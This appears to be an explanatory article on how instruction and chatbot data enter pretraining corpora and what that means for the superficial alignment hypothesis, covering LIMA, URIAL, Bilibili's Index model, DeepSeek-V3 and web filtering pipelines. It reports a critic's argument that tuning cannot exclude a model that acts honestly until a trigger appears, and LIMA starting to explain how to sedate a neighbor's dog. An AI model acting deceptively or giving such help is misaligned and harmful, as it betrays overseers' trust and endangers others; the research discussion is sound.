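# Instruction and chat data in pretraining corpora, and what counts as a base model

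## Base models, instruction data and the claim about small tuning sets

A base model is a large language model that can continue a text but has not yet been trained to act as an assistant. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude begin as base models and learn to answer requests through further training. Researchers use base models to separate what a model learned from a very large body of text from what its developer added afterwards. This works only if the original text did not already contain material like that used in the later training. Many recent training corpora do contain such material, such as chatbot answers that people posted on the web, collections of questions with good responses, and exercises written by another model. This matters for the well-known claim that about a thousand examples are enough to bring out an assistant already latent in ordinary human writing.

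### Continuing a text and answering a request

Pretraining, the long first phase of training, works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes in the start of a passage and gives a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the token which really came next gets a higher probability. For a passage x of T tokens, training tries to make this quantity small:

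−log p(x) = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), with t running from 1 to T

The same sum runs over every passage in the corpus, and corpora are enormous. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes Index-1.9B, a small model that the Chinese video company Bilibili trained on 2.8 trillion tokens.

The formula does not reward answering a question. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3, an early OpenAI base model, may well produce more requests of the same kind, as Fortune (2022) reported. A list of requests is a plausible web page. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, gave much the same explanation in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), saying that the model predicts what would follow if the prompt appeared on a random page. InstructGPT, a tuned version of GPT-3, replied to the request with a sentence about people going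 to the Moon and sending back pictures.

Instruction tuning is the further training that produces this change. It uses instruction data, which consists of requests or questions paired with responses, whether people or models wrote them. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, write its objective as the average of −log p(response | instruction) over the tuning set. This is the pretraining formula with the sum restricted to the response tokens.

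The likeness has a consequence. Suppose a page in the pretraining corpus consists of an instruction followed by a response. The rules of probability split its loss in two:

−log p(page) = −log p(instruction) − log p(response | instruction)

The second term is the instruction-tuning loss, so a model that pretrains on such pages gets some instruction tuning, whatever its developer calls the stage.

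Tuned models usually also rely on a chat template, a set of fixed markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. In the template that Hewitt and colleagues use, one marker opens the user's turn, another opens the assistant's, and a special token ends the response. The wording of the markers seems to matter little, since the study's conclusions held when meaningless labels replaced "user" and "assistant". Instruction data in a pretraining corpus may use a chat template or may only label its parts "Instruction" and "Answer".

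### Annealing and midtraining

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. Many developers now hold it constant for most of pretraining and then lower it towards the end, which is called annealing. Bilibili raised the rate to 0.0005 over the first 100 steps, held it there, and lowered it to a hundredth of that over the last 400 billion tokens. The loss drops quickly while the rate falls, and developers tend to save their best data for this period.

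Midtraining is a late stage of base training on a smaller, selected mix of data, usually during annealing. According to *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), it keeps the next-token objective and typically blends general text with question-and-answer pairs, instruction data and specialist material such as mathematics and code. The terminology is not settled. The survey treats midtraining as a separate stage between pretraining and later tuning, while *Position* (2025), a paper on how researchers evaluate base models, treats it as a sub-stage of pretraining that uses unlabeled text from particular domains. *Position* counts any model that has had no further training as a base model, which is closer to how developers use the term. The model Bilibili released as "Base" had already been annealed on a mix that included instruction data, and the company separately published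 the copy saved before annealing as an intermediate checkpoint. "Base model" here therefore means any model that its developer releases as pretrained.

*Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) found that training used examples from Flan, a collection of instruction data, 2.77 times as efficiently when they were included in the annealing phase as when they were used in an ordinary fine-tuning run after pretraining. According to the paper, this is probably because training continues without resetting the optimizer (the procedure that updates the weights) or raising the learning rate a second time.

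### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The idea that tuning mostly brings out abilities a model already has was around before it had a name. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) described InstructGPT's training as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 had but that were hard to elicit through prompts. OpenAI argued that this training had little capacity to teach the model anything new because it used less than 2% of the compute and data used in pretraining.

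In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) developed this idea into the superficial alignment hypothesis. The hypothesis holds that what a model knows and can do is "learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment, meaning the tuning stages, teaches it which formats to use with users. From this, the researchers inferred that a rather small tuning set should be enough, and they tested the inference with 1,000 examples.

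In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) point out that the hypothesis does not define "knowledge", "capabilities" or the phrase about formats. They propose measuring a task's complexity by the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on it when the program can use the model's weights. The hypothesis then becomes the claim that short programs are enough for many hard tasks. In their experiments, a few kilobytes were often enough.

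Their version takes the weights as given and makes no mention of the corpus behind them. The original wording has the same gap, because "pretraining" names a stage of training and says nothing about the kind of text in it. A model that pretrained on a million chatbot conversations could satisfy the hypothesis perfectly well. The more interesting conclusion, about ordinary text, needs a longer argument:

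1. A small tuning set turns a base model into a working assistant.
2. A set so small cannot have taught the behavior.
3. The base model had trained only on ordinary text.
4. So ordinary text taught it the behavior.

"Ordinary text" means what people wrote for other people, in roughly the proportions in which the web and books supply it. The boundary between ordinary text and instruction data is not sharp, because forum threads in which one person asks and another answers are also requests paired with responses. Zhou and colleagues took three quarters of their tuning examples from such places, among them Stack Exchange and wikiHow. Defenders of step 4 can accept this, since the presence of helpful answers in human writing is a large part of what makes the step plausible. The dispute is over text that a chatbot wrote or whose share a developer deliberately raised.

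Such material undermines premise 3. Premise 1 describes what happens when someone tunes a particular model, so it holds whatever the corpus contained. Premise 2 also holds, and may be slightly stronger, since a model already trained on requests and responses has even less to learn from a thousand more. Without premise 3, however, the inference about ordinary text fails. The conclusion may still be true, but it needs evidence from a model for which premise 3 holds. Hewitt and colleagues say their own experimental results would be less surprising if the models had in effect been instruction-tuned during pretraining.

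Outsiders cannot check premise 3 for most models. Li and colleagues at Bilibili write that public reports rarely state whether pretraining included instruction data. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) used davinci-002, an old OpenAI model, as its relatively clean example of a base model because nobody could rule out that newer ones such as Llama and Mistral had trained on other models' output.

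### What the experiments measure

Let S(D, n) be how well a model behaves as an assistant after pretraining on corpus D and tuning on n examples, with model size, amount of pretraining and example quality held fixed. Step 4 is a claim about S(ordinary text, 1,000), but an experiment on a recent base model often measures S(ordinary text plus instruction data, 1,000).

The following scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, are invented to show how the two can differ.

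| Tuning examples (n) | S(ordinary text, n) | S(ordinary text plus instruction data, n) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 35 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 70 |
| 50,000 | 70 | 75 |

A researcher who sees only the right-hand column finds that 1,000 examples produce a score of 70, and may conclude that pretraining on ordinary text plus 1,000 examples is enough to produce a capable assistant. In the left-hand column, the same 1,000 examples produce a score of 40, and reaching 70 takes fifty times as many. If S(ordinary text, 1,000) had been 68 instead, the conclusion would have been nearly right, even though the researcher tested the wrong model. The researcher can't distinguish these two cases using the right-hand column alone.

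There are few real measurements for the left-hand column. Tu and colleagues cite work in which making about 1% of midtraining samples instruction data markedly reduced the instruction tuning needed later. The effect is in the same direction as the one assumed in the invented table.

Li and colleagues at Bilibili ran the cleanest comparison of corpora, though they did not tune the resulting models. They continued training from one checkpoint in two separate runs of 50,000 steps each, while the learning rate fell. Both runs used natural text with an increased share of books, papers and encyclopedias, and the only difference was that one added 7% instruction data. Adding it raised the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, from 43.75 to 51.21, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 12.81 to 28.89. The score on HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely ending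 to a passage, fell from 63.21 to 57.80, but it rose from 62.63 to 80.69 in the pair of full models that Bilibili released, so the HellaSwag results don't support a firm conclusion.

If the comparison ran at the main model's batch size of 4 million tokens per step, the 7 percent of the annealing mix that was instruction data came to about 14 billion tokens. That is nearly 19,000 times the size of the tuning set used by Zhou and colleagues, which held about 750,000 tokens. The comparison's results are exam scores at n = 0, and a model can pass exams without being a good assistant. Bilibili built its chat model from the version with instruction data and reports no chat model built from the other, so the comparison does not measure S(ordinary text, n) for any tuning set.

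### Four routes into the corpus

Assistant-like text gets into a base model's training by four routes:

- **Scraped chatbot output:** people post chatbot answers and whole conversations on public web pages, and crawlers collect them along with everything else.
- **Curated instruction sets:** developers add ready-made collections of requests and responses to the training mix, most often during annealing.
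- **Synthetic questions and answers:** a language model turns existing documents into exercises with solutions, which then replace or join the originals.
- **Data selection that favors assistant-like text:** a filter ranks ordinary web pages by their likeness to instruction data, and the developer keeps the top of the ranking.

Web scraping can bring chatbot answers into a corpus without anyone intending it. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that it noticed answers from OpenAI's models on web pages in its corpus. Whole conversations are also easy to find. *ShareChat* (2025) assembled a dataset of them by searching the Internet Archive for the public addresses that chatbot services create when a user shares a chat.

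Curated sets have grown into a main component of annealing data. *MiniCPM* (2024) mixed instruction-tuning data into the annealing of a small model, and its developers still found a separate tuning stage necessary. *Loop the Loopies!* (July 2026) describes an annealing pool of about 1.26 trillion tokens, of which 351 billion (27.8%) were tuning-style data.

Synthetic data can even replace ordinary text entirely. *FineInstructions* (2026) matches each web document with six instruction templates, generates a question and answer from each, and keeps a random selection whose total length is no greater than the document's, about three pairs per document. This produced roughly 23 billion tokens from one corpus and 300 billion from another, and the developers pretrained models on them. Premise 3 is false for these models from the first training step.

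Selection is the hardest route to detect, because every page it keeps may be human writing. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, trained a simple classifier to tell good pages from random ones. Their good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic instruction dataset, and from popular answers on a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Models trained on the classifier's top 10% of pages averaged 41.0 on a group of standard tasks, against 37.5 when the good examples came from Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes the recipe among current methods and notes that instruction-formatted and question-and-answer text dominates its good examples. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) rebuilt the classifier and found well-formed text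 among the lowest-scoring pages. The paper suggests that the classifier had learned to treat news articles and other prose outside the question-and-answer form as low quality. The DataComp-LM team checked whether its filter removed the benefit of later instruction tuning and found that tuning still helped. That result doesn't show how much tuning a model would need after a neutral filter.

All four routes differ from benchmark leakage, in which a test's questions and answers appear in the corpus and a model can score well by recall. Instruction data can contain no test questions and still train a model to respond to requests. Developers mostly look for leaks by matching runs of words between the corpus and the test, which won't detect unrelated instruction data such as a recipe written by a chatbot. In the DataComp-LM work, Li and colleagues removed the overlaps they could detect with MMLU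 and HellaSwag and trained again. The MMLU score rose from 51.8 to 52.7 and the HellaSwag score from 77.9 to 78.4. Leakage therefore probably did not explain their results, but both versions of the corpus had passed through the filter that prefers instruction-like pages. Some material belongs to both categories. Worked solutions to GSM8K's practice problems, for example, are instruction data and also direct preparation for the GSM8K test. The Bilibili report cites an earlier finding that some developers appear to have included such solutions in pretraining without disclosing it.

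## LIMA and URIAL: assistant behavior from a thousand examples or a prompt

Two papers from 2023 supplied most of the early evidence that it takes very little to turn a base model into an assistant. LIMA is a model that Zhou and colleagues, most of them at Meta, made by tuning a base model on 1,000 examples. URIAL is a fixed prompt of about a thousand tokens that draws assistant-like answers from a base model without changing its weights. Both papers used comparisons with assistants that are now long out of date, so their rankings are only of historical interest. Their base models' pretraining data still matters, because premise 3 depends on what it contained.

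### LIMA's thousand examples

LIMA started from the largest model in Meta's first LLaMA family, which has 65 billion weights. Of the 1,000 tuning examples, 400 came from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, and 50 from Natural Instructions, a collection of language tasks. Another 150 were short pieces from a Reddit forum for creative writing, and the researchers wrote the other 200 themselves.

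LIMA filtered and edited its web material to read like an assistant's answers. It took the top answers to highly rated Stack Exchange questions and dropped any that were under 1,200 characters, used the first person or mentioned other answers. It replaced the opening "This article" in wikiHow articles with "The following answer". The answers the researchers wrote themselves kept a consistent tone and often acknowledged the question before answering it. Thirteen examples showed the assistant refusing all or part of a harmful request.

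In the main test, crowd workers compared answers from LIMA and another model on 300 prompts. They preferred LIMA's answer or saw no significant difference in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's choices between answers to guide training. These figures include ties, so workers preferred GPT-4's answer in the other 57% of its comparisons. LIMA also tended to beat the same LLaMA model tuned on Alpaca, a dataset of 52,000 examples collected from an OpenAI model. When the researchers graded 50 of LIMA's answers themselves, they rated half as excellent and found that six failed to do what the prompt asked.

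Zhou and colleagues then tested whether more examples or more varied examples would help. They tuned the 7-billion-weight LLaMA and had ChatGPT grade its helpfulness from 1 to 6. A model tuned on 2,000 Stack Exchange answers, which cover many kinds of questions, scored significantly higher than one tuned on 2,000 wikiHow articles, where every prompt is a "how to". Filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised the score by half a point. Using up to sixteen times as many answers did not improve it.

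In the invented table of S(D, n), the scores for ordinary text keep rising between 1,000 and 50,000 examples. LIMA's real curve was flat, which is some evidence in favor of small tuning sets. The evidence isn't strong, because every added example came from the same source and a single grader judged only helpfulness. The model may have had nothing left to learn from more forum answers, but it might have learned a lot from 30,000 examples of other kinds.

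LIMA's 1,000 training examples were all single exchanges. In ten live test conversations, the model could refer back to earlier turns, but in six of them it stopped following the prompt within three exchanges. The researchers then added 30 dialogues, ten they wrote themselves and twenty edited from Stack Exchange comment threads, and tuned the base model again. The share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. Adding six examples that asked for a particular structure had a similar effect. After training on them, the model could write a marketing plan under prescribed headings, although the tuning set contained no marketing plan.

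This result is the paper's best evidence for premise 2, though the test covered only ten conversations and the researchers did the labeling themselves. It's hard to see how a model could learn to hold a conversation from 30 example conversations if it hadn't been nearly able to do so already.

### The early criticism

LIMA drew hostility on AI alignment forums. One post, *MetaAI*, described the paper as "straightforwardly misleading". *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false* briefly disputes the inference that a small set of examples can "sufficiently" tune a model, with one argument about the evidence and another about what examples can do in principle.

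The critic said the evidence was unusually bare and included no benchmark tests. This complaint has held up well, because a preference vote records only which answer a reader liked, and readers can like a wrong answer. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B, a later Meta model, on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The copy tuned on mathematics was far more accurate. But GPT-4o, judging with the LIMA paper's comparison prompt, more often preferred the answers from the copy tuned on LIMA's data, even though many of them were wrong. LIMA's win rates probably reflect how its answers read much more than whether they were right.

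This narrows LIMA's result but doesn't refute the hypothesis. The hypothesis predicts that a model will learn an assistant's manner, but no extra mathematics, from 1,000 general examples. The gain from the mathematics examples is harder to interpret, because they could have taught the model some mathematics or only to write out solutions in steps.

The critic's other argument is that a base model has learned to imitate dishonest and harmful writers as well as helpful ones. A small set of good answers is consistent with an honest writer, but equally consistent with a dishonest one who behaves well until some trigger appears, so tuning on that set can't rule out the dishonest writer. A reader objected that the hypothesis was never meant as a guarantee, which seems right. The argument is also broader than the critic needs, since 50,000 good answers are as compatible with the dishonest writer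 as 1,000 are. If it works, it counts against all tuning on examples. The critic exempts RLHF from it.

LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. When asked how to drug a neighbor's barking dog without anyone noticing, it suggested a sedating allergy medicine and began to explain the dosing. The paper gives no comparable figure for the rival assistants. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that LIMA was less robust than commercial products.

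The critic concedes that nobody had said what "sufficiently" means, and that 80% might count. Vergara-Browne and colleagues later addressed that vagueness with a definition based on program length. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), Meta's own next step, gives a more practical idea of the standard. It cites LIMA with approval and reports that the chat model improved when the team set aside millions of third-party examples in favor of fewer, better ones. The team stopped at 27,540 examples, then collected more than 1.4 million human comparisons between answers for RLHF. They agreed that quality matters more than quantity, but a thousand examples were not enough for a product.

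### URIAL's comparison of token choices

LIMA supports the hypothesis indirectly, by showing that little tuning is enough. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) examines token by token what difference tuning makes.

Their method takes a base model and a tuned version of it. The tuned model receives a query q and writes an answer o₁, o₂, and so on, always choosing its most probable token. At each position t, the base model then receives the query and the tuned model's answer up to that point, and ranks all possible next tokens. The quantity of interest is

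η(t) = the rank of oₜ under P_base( · | q, o₁, …, oₜ₋₁)

If η is 1, both models would have chosen the same token, and the position counts as unshifted. It counts as marginal if η is 2 or 3, and as shifted if η is greater than 3.

Over 1,000 queries, 77.7% of positions were unshifted, 14.5% marginal and 7.8% shifted. In a comparison of Llama 2 7B and its chat version on a question about the smallest breed of dog, "Chihuahua" and the details of its size fell on unshifted positions. The shifted tokens were mostly words of style or caution, such as "Thank", "However", "Remember" and "cannot". The models disagreed most at the start of an answer and less as it went on. Three pairs of models gave similar results, with between 5% and 7% of tokens shifted. One pair was Llama 2 and Vicuna, which was tuned on about 70,000 conversations shared by ChatGPT users, according to *Chasing Shadows* (2025).

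These percentages somewhat overstate how closely the base model's behavior matches the tuned model's. The base model predicts each token from an answer the tuned model has already started, so it never has to begin one itself. In a 200-token answer, 22.3% disagreement is about 45 tokens where the base model's first choice was different, and a different token near the beginning could lead to another question instead of an answer. Much of any English sentence is also predictable, so even two unrelated language models would agree on a fair share of the tokens.

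The comparison shows that the base model can supply most of an answer's content once the answer is under way, but not where the model learned to do so. A model pretrained on chat transcripts would presumably have even fewer shifted tokens, and on this measure it would appear to support the hypothesis more strongly. Lin and colleagues list tracing the shifts back to training data as future work.

### Three examples in a prompt

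If tuning mainly changes the opening and the style, a prompt might have the same effect. URIAL's prompt begins with a general description of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, adapted from the one used with Llama 2's chat model. Three questions with example answers follow, and then the user's query. One answer is a refusal to help torture a friend who stole money, another gives a detective advice on lawful interrogation, and the last lists sources of renewable energy. Lin and colleagues wrote the answers in ChatGPT's style, with a friendly opening, usually a numbered list, and a closing remark. The prefix is 1,011 tokens long and the same for every query.

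They tested it on 1,000 instructions. GPT-4 scored the answers to 800 of them from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT scored the other 200 for safety. The averages over the six scores were as follows.

| Base model | Bare question-and-answer template | URIAL, three examples | Developer's tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
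| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |
| Mistral 7B | no figure | 4.63 | 4.44 |

For two of the three models, the untuned version with a prompt scored higher than the version its developer had tuned. The style of the examples accounted for much of the improvement. Three plain examples raised Llama 2 7B only to 3.18, and three examples picked for each query from a store of 800,000 raised it to 3.72. A second set of three restyled examples worked as well with Mistral as the first set. Llama 2 7B improved most in safety, from 1.57 to 4.29, and one of URIAL's three examples shows a refusal.

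There are reasons to be cautious about these wins. The judges were OpenAI models, whose style the prompt imitates, although human judges agreed with them in 87.8% of paired comparisons. Mistral's tuned version was also a weak baseline. *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a "simple and preliminary demonstration" made from public instruction datasets. Lin and colleagues don't recommend replacing tuning everywhere, since coding, mathematics and work as an agent may still require it.

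Without examples (the left-hand column of the table), base models repeated the question, made up further questions or added loosely related background. In the conference version of the paper, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2024) still find the scores of Llama 2 7B not too disappointing, because it got 3.05 for helpfulness on a scale where 3 means neutral. One might expect roughly this score from a model trained on many questions with answers but few conversations with an assistant.

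### What the base models had read

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so text collected before then can contain hardly any chatbot transcripts. It could still contain output from earlier models such as GPT-3, and the curated instruction sets that researchers had already published.

The best-documented corpus of the three is the one behind LIMA. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) gives its size as 1.4 trillion tokens and lists seven sources with their shares. Five snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, make up 67% and date from 2017 to 2020. C4, a cleaned-up set of web pages, makes up another 15% and dates from April 2019, according to *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025). So 82% of the training text is at least about two years older than ChatGPT. Books and Wikipedia make up 4.5% each, and the Wikipedia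 text dates from June to August 2022.

The paper doesn't give dates for the remaining 9% of the data, which consists of code from GitHub, scientific papers and Stack Exchange. It came out in February 2023 and mentions about five months of development, so most of the data was probably collected before ChatGPT appeared. The Stack Exchange portion could include a few weeks of chatbot answers if it was downloaded late, and the GitHub portion could include a stray instruction dataset, but both would be very small relative to the 1.4 trillion tokens.

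Selection seems not to have favored assistant-like text either, because Meta's filter for Common Crawl kept pages that resembled the references cited in Wikipedia.

*RedPajama* (2024) tried to rebuild LLaMA's training corpus and noted that Meta does not specify the exact crawl snapshots or the details of the filter. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) estimates what a tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, was trained on by examining the order in which it learned to merge characters. For LLaMA, the languages matched Meta's description, but the mix of domains looked very different from the published one. The tokenizer may have been trained on a different sample from the model. Either way, the finding casts doubt on the published domain shares but not on the crawl dates.

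Touvron and colleagues say that Llama 2's 2 trillion pretraining tokens came from a new mix of publicly available sources, with extra weight on the most factual ones and nothing from Meta's own products, but they give no breakdown. The model card states that the pretraining data ends in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release, which rules out chatbot transcripts almost as firmly as the LLaMA dates do. However, several curated instruction sets were public by then and would fit the description "publicly available sources". The paper gives no sign that Meta included any of them in pretraining, but it doesn't rule this out.

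Jiang and colleagues describe Mistral 7B's architecture and benchmark scores but give no information about its pretraining corpus, not even its size or dates. They say they used no proprietary data to tune the instruction-following version, but don't say whether this was also true of pretraining. The paper appeared in October 2023, when people had been posting ChatGPT's answers online for more than ten months.

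| | LLaMA 65B (LIMA) | Llama 2 (URIAL) | Mistral 7B (URIAL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus size in tokens | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion | unknown |
| Dates | web crawls 2017–2020, Wikipedia to August 2022 | up to September 2022 | unknown |
| Sources | seven, with shares | "publicly available", no shares | unknown |
| Room for ChatGPT transcripts | almost none | almost none | unknown |
| Room for curated instruction sets | very little | unknown | unknown |

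Lin and colleagues state, without a citation, that their three base models "are not tuned with any instruction data". Even if true, this wouldn't rule out instruction data in the pretraining corpora, because their definition of a base model excludes instruction tuning after pretraining but not instruction data during pretraining.

Premise 3 is close to true for LIMA's base model, so LIMA provides one of the few real measurements of S(ordinary text, 1,000), though a rough one. Tests on newer base models, such as the Llama 3 test in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, measure it only if we know what data those models were pretrained on. The same is true of later experiments that use LIMA's examples in new ways, such as Hewitt and colleagues' tuning on the responses alone.

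URIAL's widest margin over a tuned version, 0.19 points, came with Mistral, the model whose pretraining corpus is undisclosed. Lin and colleagues attribute Mistral's lead over Llama 2 7B to better pretraining. That may fully explain it, but a corpus with more assistant-like text would also produce a lead. Without Mistral, the case rests on Llama 2 70B, which beat its tuned version by 0.07 points and whose pretraining text almost certainly contained no ChatGPT conversations. This margin is smaller, but the result is much more useful for a claim about ordinary text.

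### Questions and answers on the ordinary web

A pretraining corpus with no chatbot text still contains many answered questions from help forums, FAQ pages and how-to sites. Most of LIMA's tuning examples came from sites like these.

Stack Exchange supplied 2% of LLaMA's training tokens, or about 28 billion. That is more than 37,000 times the size of LIMA's tuning set and about twice the instruction data in Bilibili's annealing comparison. Meta removed the web formatting and sorted the answers to each question by score, so a typical document was a question followed directly by its highest-scoring answer. By the split of the loss given earlier, training on such a document already includes some instruction tuning. Some of LIMA's 400 Stack Exchange examples may have been in the corpus almost word for word, because Meta used the 28 largest sites and Zhou and colleagues picked the most popular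 questions from a wider range of sites.

Exam questions also appear in pretraining data. Touvron and colleagues searched Llama 2's corpus for the 14,042 questions of MMLU. For 1,536 of them, at least 80% of the tokens were in long passages that also appeared in the corpus.

One could conclude that premise 3 was never true of any model. LLaMA was pretrained on billions of tokens of requests and responses before it was tuned on LIMA's thousand examples. On this view, LIMA shows that a small tuning set works for a model that has already trained on an enormous amount of similar data.

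At least for these two papers, forum answers are better treated as part of what the hypothesis is about. If tuning only selects a format that the model was already trained on, something like that format must occur in human writing, and Stack Exchange is an obvious place to look for it. LLaMA's developers also didn't inflate the site's share much. The model was trained on the Stack Exchange text 1.03 times on average, about as often as on the web crawls, and on Wikipedia and the books more than twice. But the developers did choose to include a complete, cleaned copy of the site, and its 2% share is probably more than a random sample of the web would contain.

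Forum text also differs from an assistant's answers. LIMA's researchers had to remove first-person answers and references to other posts. They trusted Reddit's top answers so little that they used its general question forum only for test prompts, without the replies. Consistent with this difference, LIMA was good at single answers, which are common on forums, but poor at sustained conversation until it was trained on 30 dialogues. A base model that had trained on millions of chatbot conversations would probably have needed those dialogues less. Touvron and colleagues had also remarked that LLaMA 65B could already follow basic instructions before any tuning.

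So naturally occurring answers don't refute premise 3, provided that "ordinary text" includes them, but they limit what we can conclude from it. The two papers suggest that human writing that includes many answered questions is enough to prepare a model for a small tuning set or a good prompt. They don't show that novels, news and encyclopedias would be enough, because neither team tested a model trained without the question-and-answer sites.

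## DeepSeek-V3-Base: chatbot answers scraped from the web

Meta took LLaMA's web text from crawls that ended in 2020, before ChatGPT existed, but a developer who crawls the web today collects ChatGPT answers without trying to. DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, two years after ChatGPT came out, and had pretrained its base model on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). According to an appendix to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek used only plain web pages and e-books and added no synthetic data, but some of the pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers". The company acknowledges that its base model may have picked up knowledge from other models this way. It also says that it did not intentionally include OpenAI output in the cooldown, its name for annealing, and that all the data in that phase came from crawling.

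The disclosure gives no count of the answers and no method for recognizing them, and the word "intentionally" does not rule out scraped answers in the cooldown data too. Premise 3 is therefore false for DeepSeek-V3-Base by its developer's own account, but the extent to which the data departs from it is unknown.

### Why it matters for R1-Zero

DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to V3-Base, without first tuning it on example answers. The company presents the result as evidence that "pure reinforcement learning" can bring about reasoning. For each question, the model writes 16 answers. A rule-based checker gives answer i a reward rᵢ, which depends on whether the result is correct and whether the reasoning and the answer sit inside the prescribed tags. The procedure then computes an advantage for each answer:

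Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If all 16 answers fail in the same way, every reward equals the mean, so the question provides no useful signal. The method therefore needs a base model that already gets some questions right.

Reinforcement learning raised V3-Base's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%. The prompt introduced each question as part of a conversation between a user and an assistant, a format familiar to any model trained on chat transcripts. DeepSeek attributes part of the improvement to the mathematics and code in the pretraining corpus, which it says exposed the base model to a large amount of reasoning, so that it could produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning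 to select from.

Much of that material was presumably written by people, and textbooks and forums might have been enough to reach 15.6%. The scraped answers also seem unlikely to explain the later gains. R1-Zero's responses grew to thousands of tokens, and it often stopped to recheck a step, while the solutions people copy from a chatbot are usually finished ones. Still, R1-Zero's results don't show that reinforcement learning would have worked as well on a model trained only on ordinary text. The same problem applies to Qwen's base models, which have their own reasoning habits and refusals.

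R1-Zero also doesn't test small tuning sets. It trained on no example answers, but it generated 512 responses in each of 10,400 training steps, or about 5.3 million responses. DeepSeek-V3's chat version is closer to the original claim, since all its tuning took 5,000 of the company's reported 2.788 million processor hours, or about 0.2%. OpenAI used a similar figure to argue that tuning had taught InstructGPT little. DeepSeek-V3's figure may support premise 2, but it doesn't support premise 3.

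### From a chat window to a corpus

Chatbot answers reach the web when users publish whole conversations through a chatbot's share button or paste single answers into forum threads, often without saying where they came from. Site owners also publish machine-written articles, and researchers release collections of conversations. According to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), the version of ShareChat available in August 2026 held 129,584 publicly shared conversations, 94,086 of them with ChatGPT. WildChat-4.8M, a larger collection, consists of ChatGPT conversations whose users agreed to share them.

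Such collections are tiny next to a pretraining corpus but can still be enormous by the standards of instruction tuning. If DeepSeek's data included five million conversations averaging 2,000 tokens each, they would total 10 billion tokens. That would be less than 0.1% of the corpus and about 13,000 times the size of LIMA's tuning set.

The next step is crawling. Common Crawl takes a snapshot of publicly accessible pages about once a month, and most developers then clean its snapshots in broadly similar ways. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes the pipeline behind FineWeb, a public corpus of 15 trillion tokens from 96 snapshots. The pipeline extracts the text from each page, applies basic filters and removes near-duplicates within each snapshot. It also rejects a page if 12% or less of its lines end in punctuation, if repeated lines contain 10% or more of its characters, or if 67% or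 more of its lines are shorter than 30 characters.

None of these rules concerns who wrote the page, and a typical chatbot answer passes them because it has complete sentences and little repetition. Deduplication doesn't help much either. It catches copies of the same answer, but a chatbot words its answer differently each time, so a hundred replies to one question can survive as separate documents. And because FineWeb's developers removed duplicates only within each snapshot, a page that stays online for a year can enter the corpus several times.

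*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) traced much worse machine text along this route, using pages from Nepenthes, a tool that traps crawlers in a maze of generated nonsense. Common Crawl had captured 36 of the maze's pages in two snapshots from 2025, and the researchers found one of them in FineWeb, with a timestamp that matched the capture to the second. The language filter had rated its text as English with a confidence of 0.985. In the researchers' reproduction of the pipeline, 3% of the maze pages survived. The filters therefore remove most gibberish, but fluent chatbot answers have far fewer of the flaws they detect.

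### Classifiers that favor answers

Many developers then rank the surviving pages with a quality classifier, such as DataComp-LM's, which favors instruction-like text. The possible effect on chatbot text follows from simple arithmetic. Let p be the share of chatbot pages before selection, a the fraction of them that the classifier keeps, and k the fraction of all pages that it keeps. Then

share after selection = p × a / k

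If the classifier keeps chatbot pages at the same rate as other pages, a equals k and the share of chatbot text stays the same. With k at 10%, as in DataComp-LM, the share can rise at most tenfold. For example, if the starting share were 2% and the classifier kept 40% of chatbot pages (both invented figures), the share would rise to 8%.

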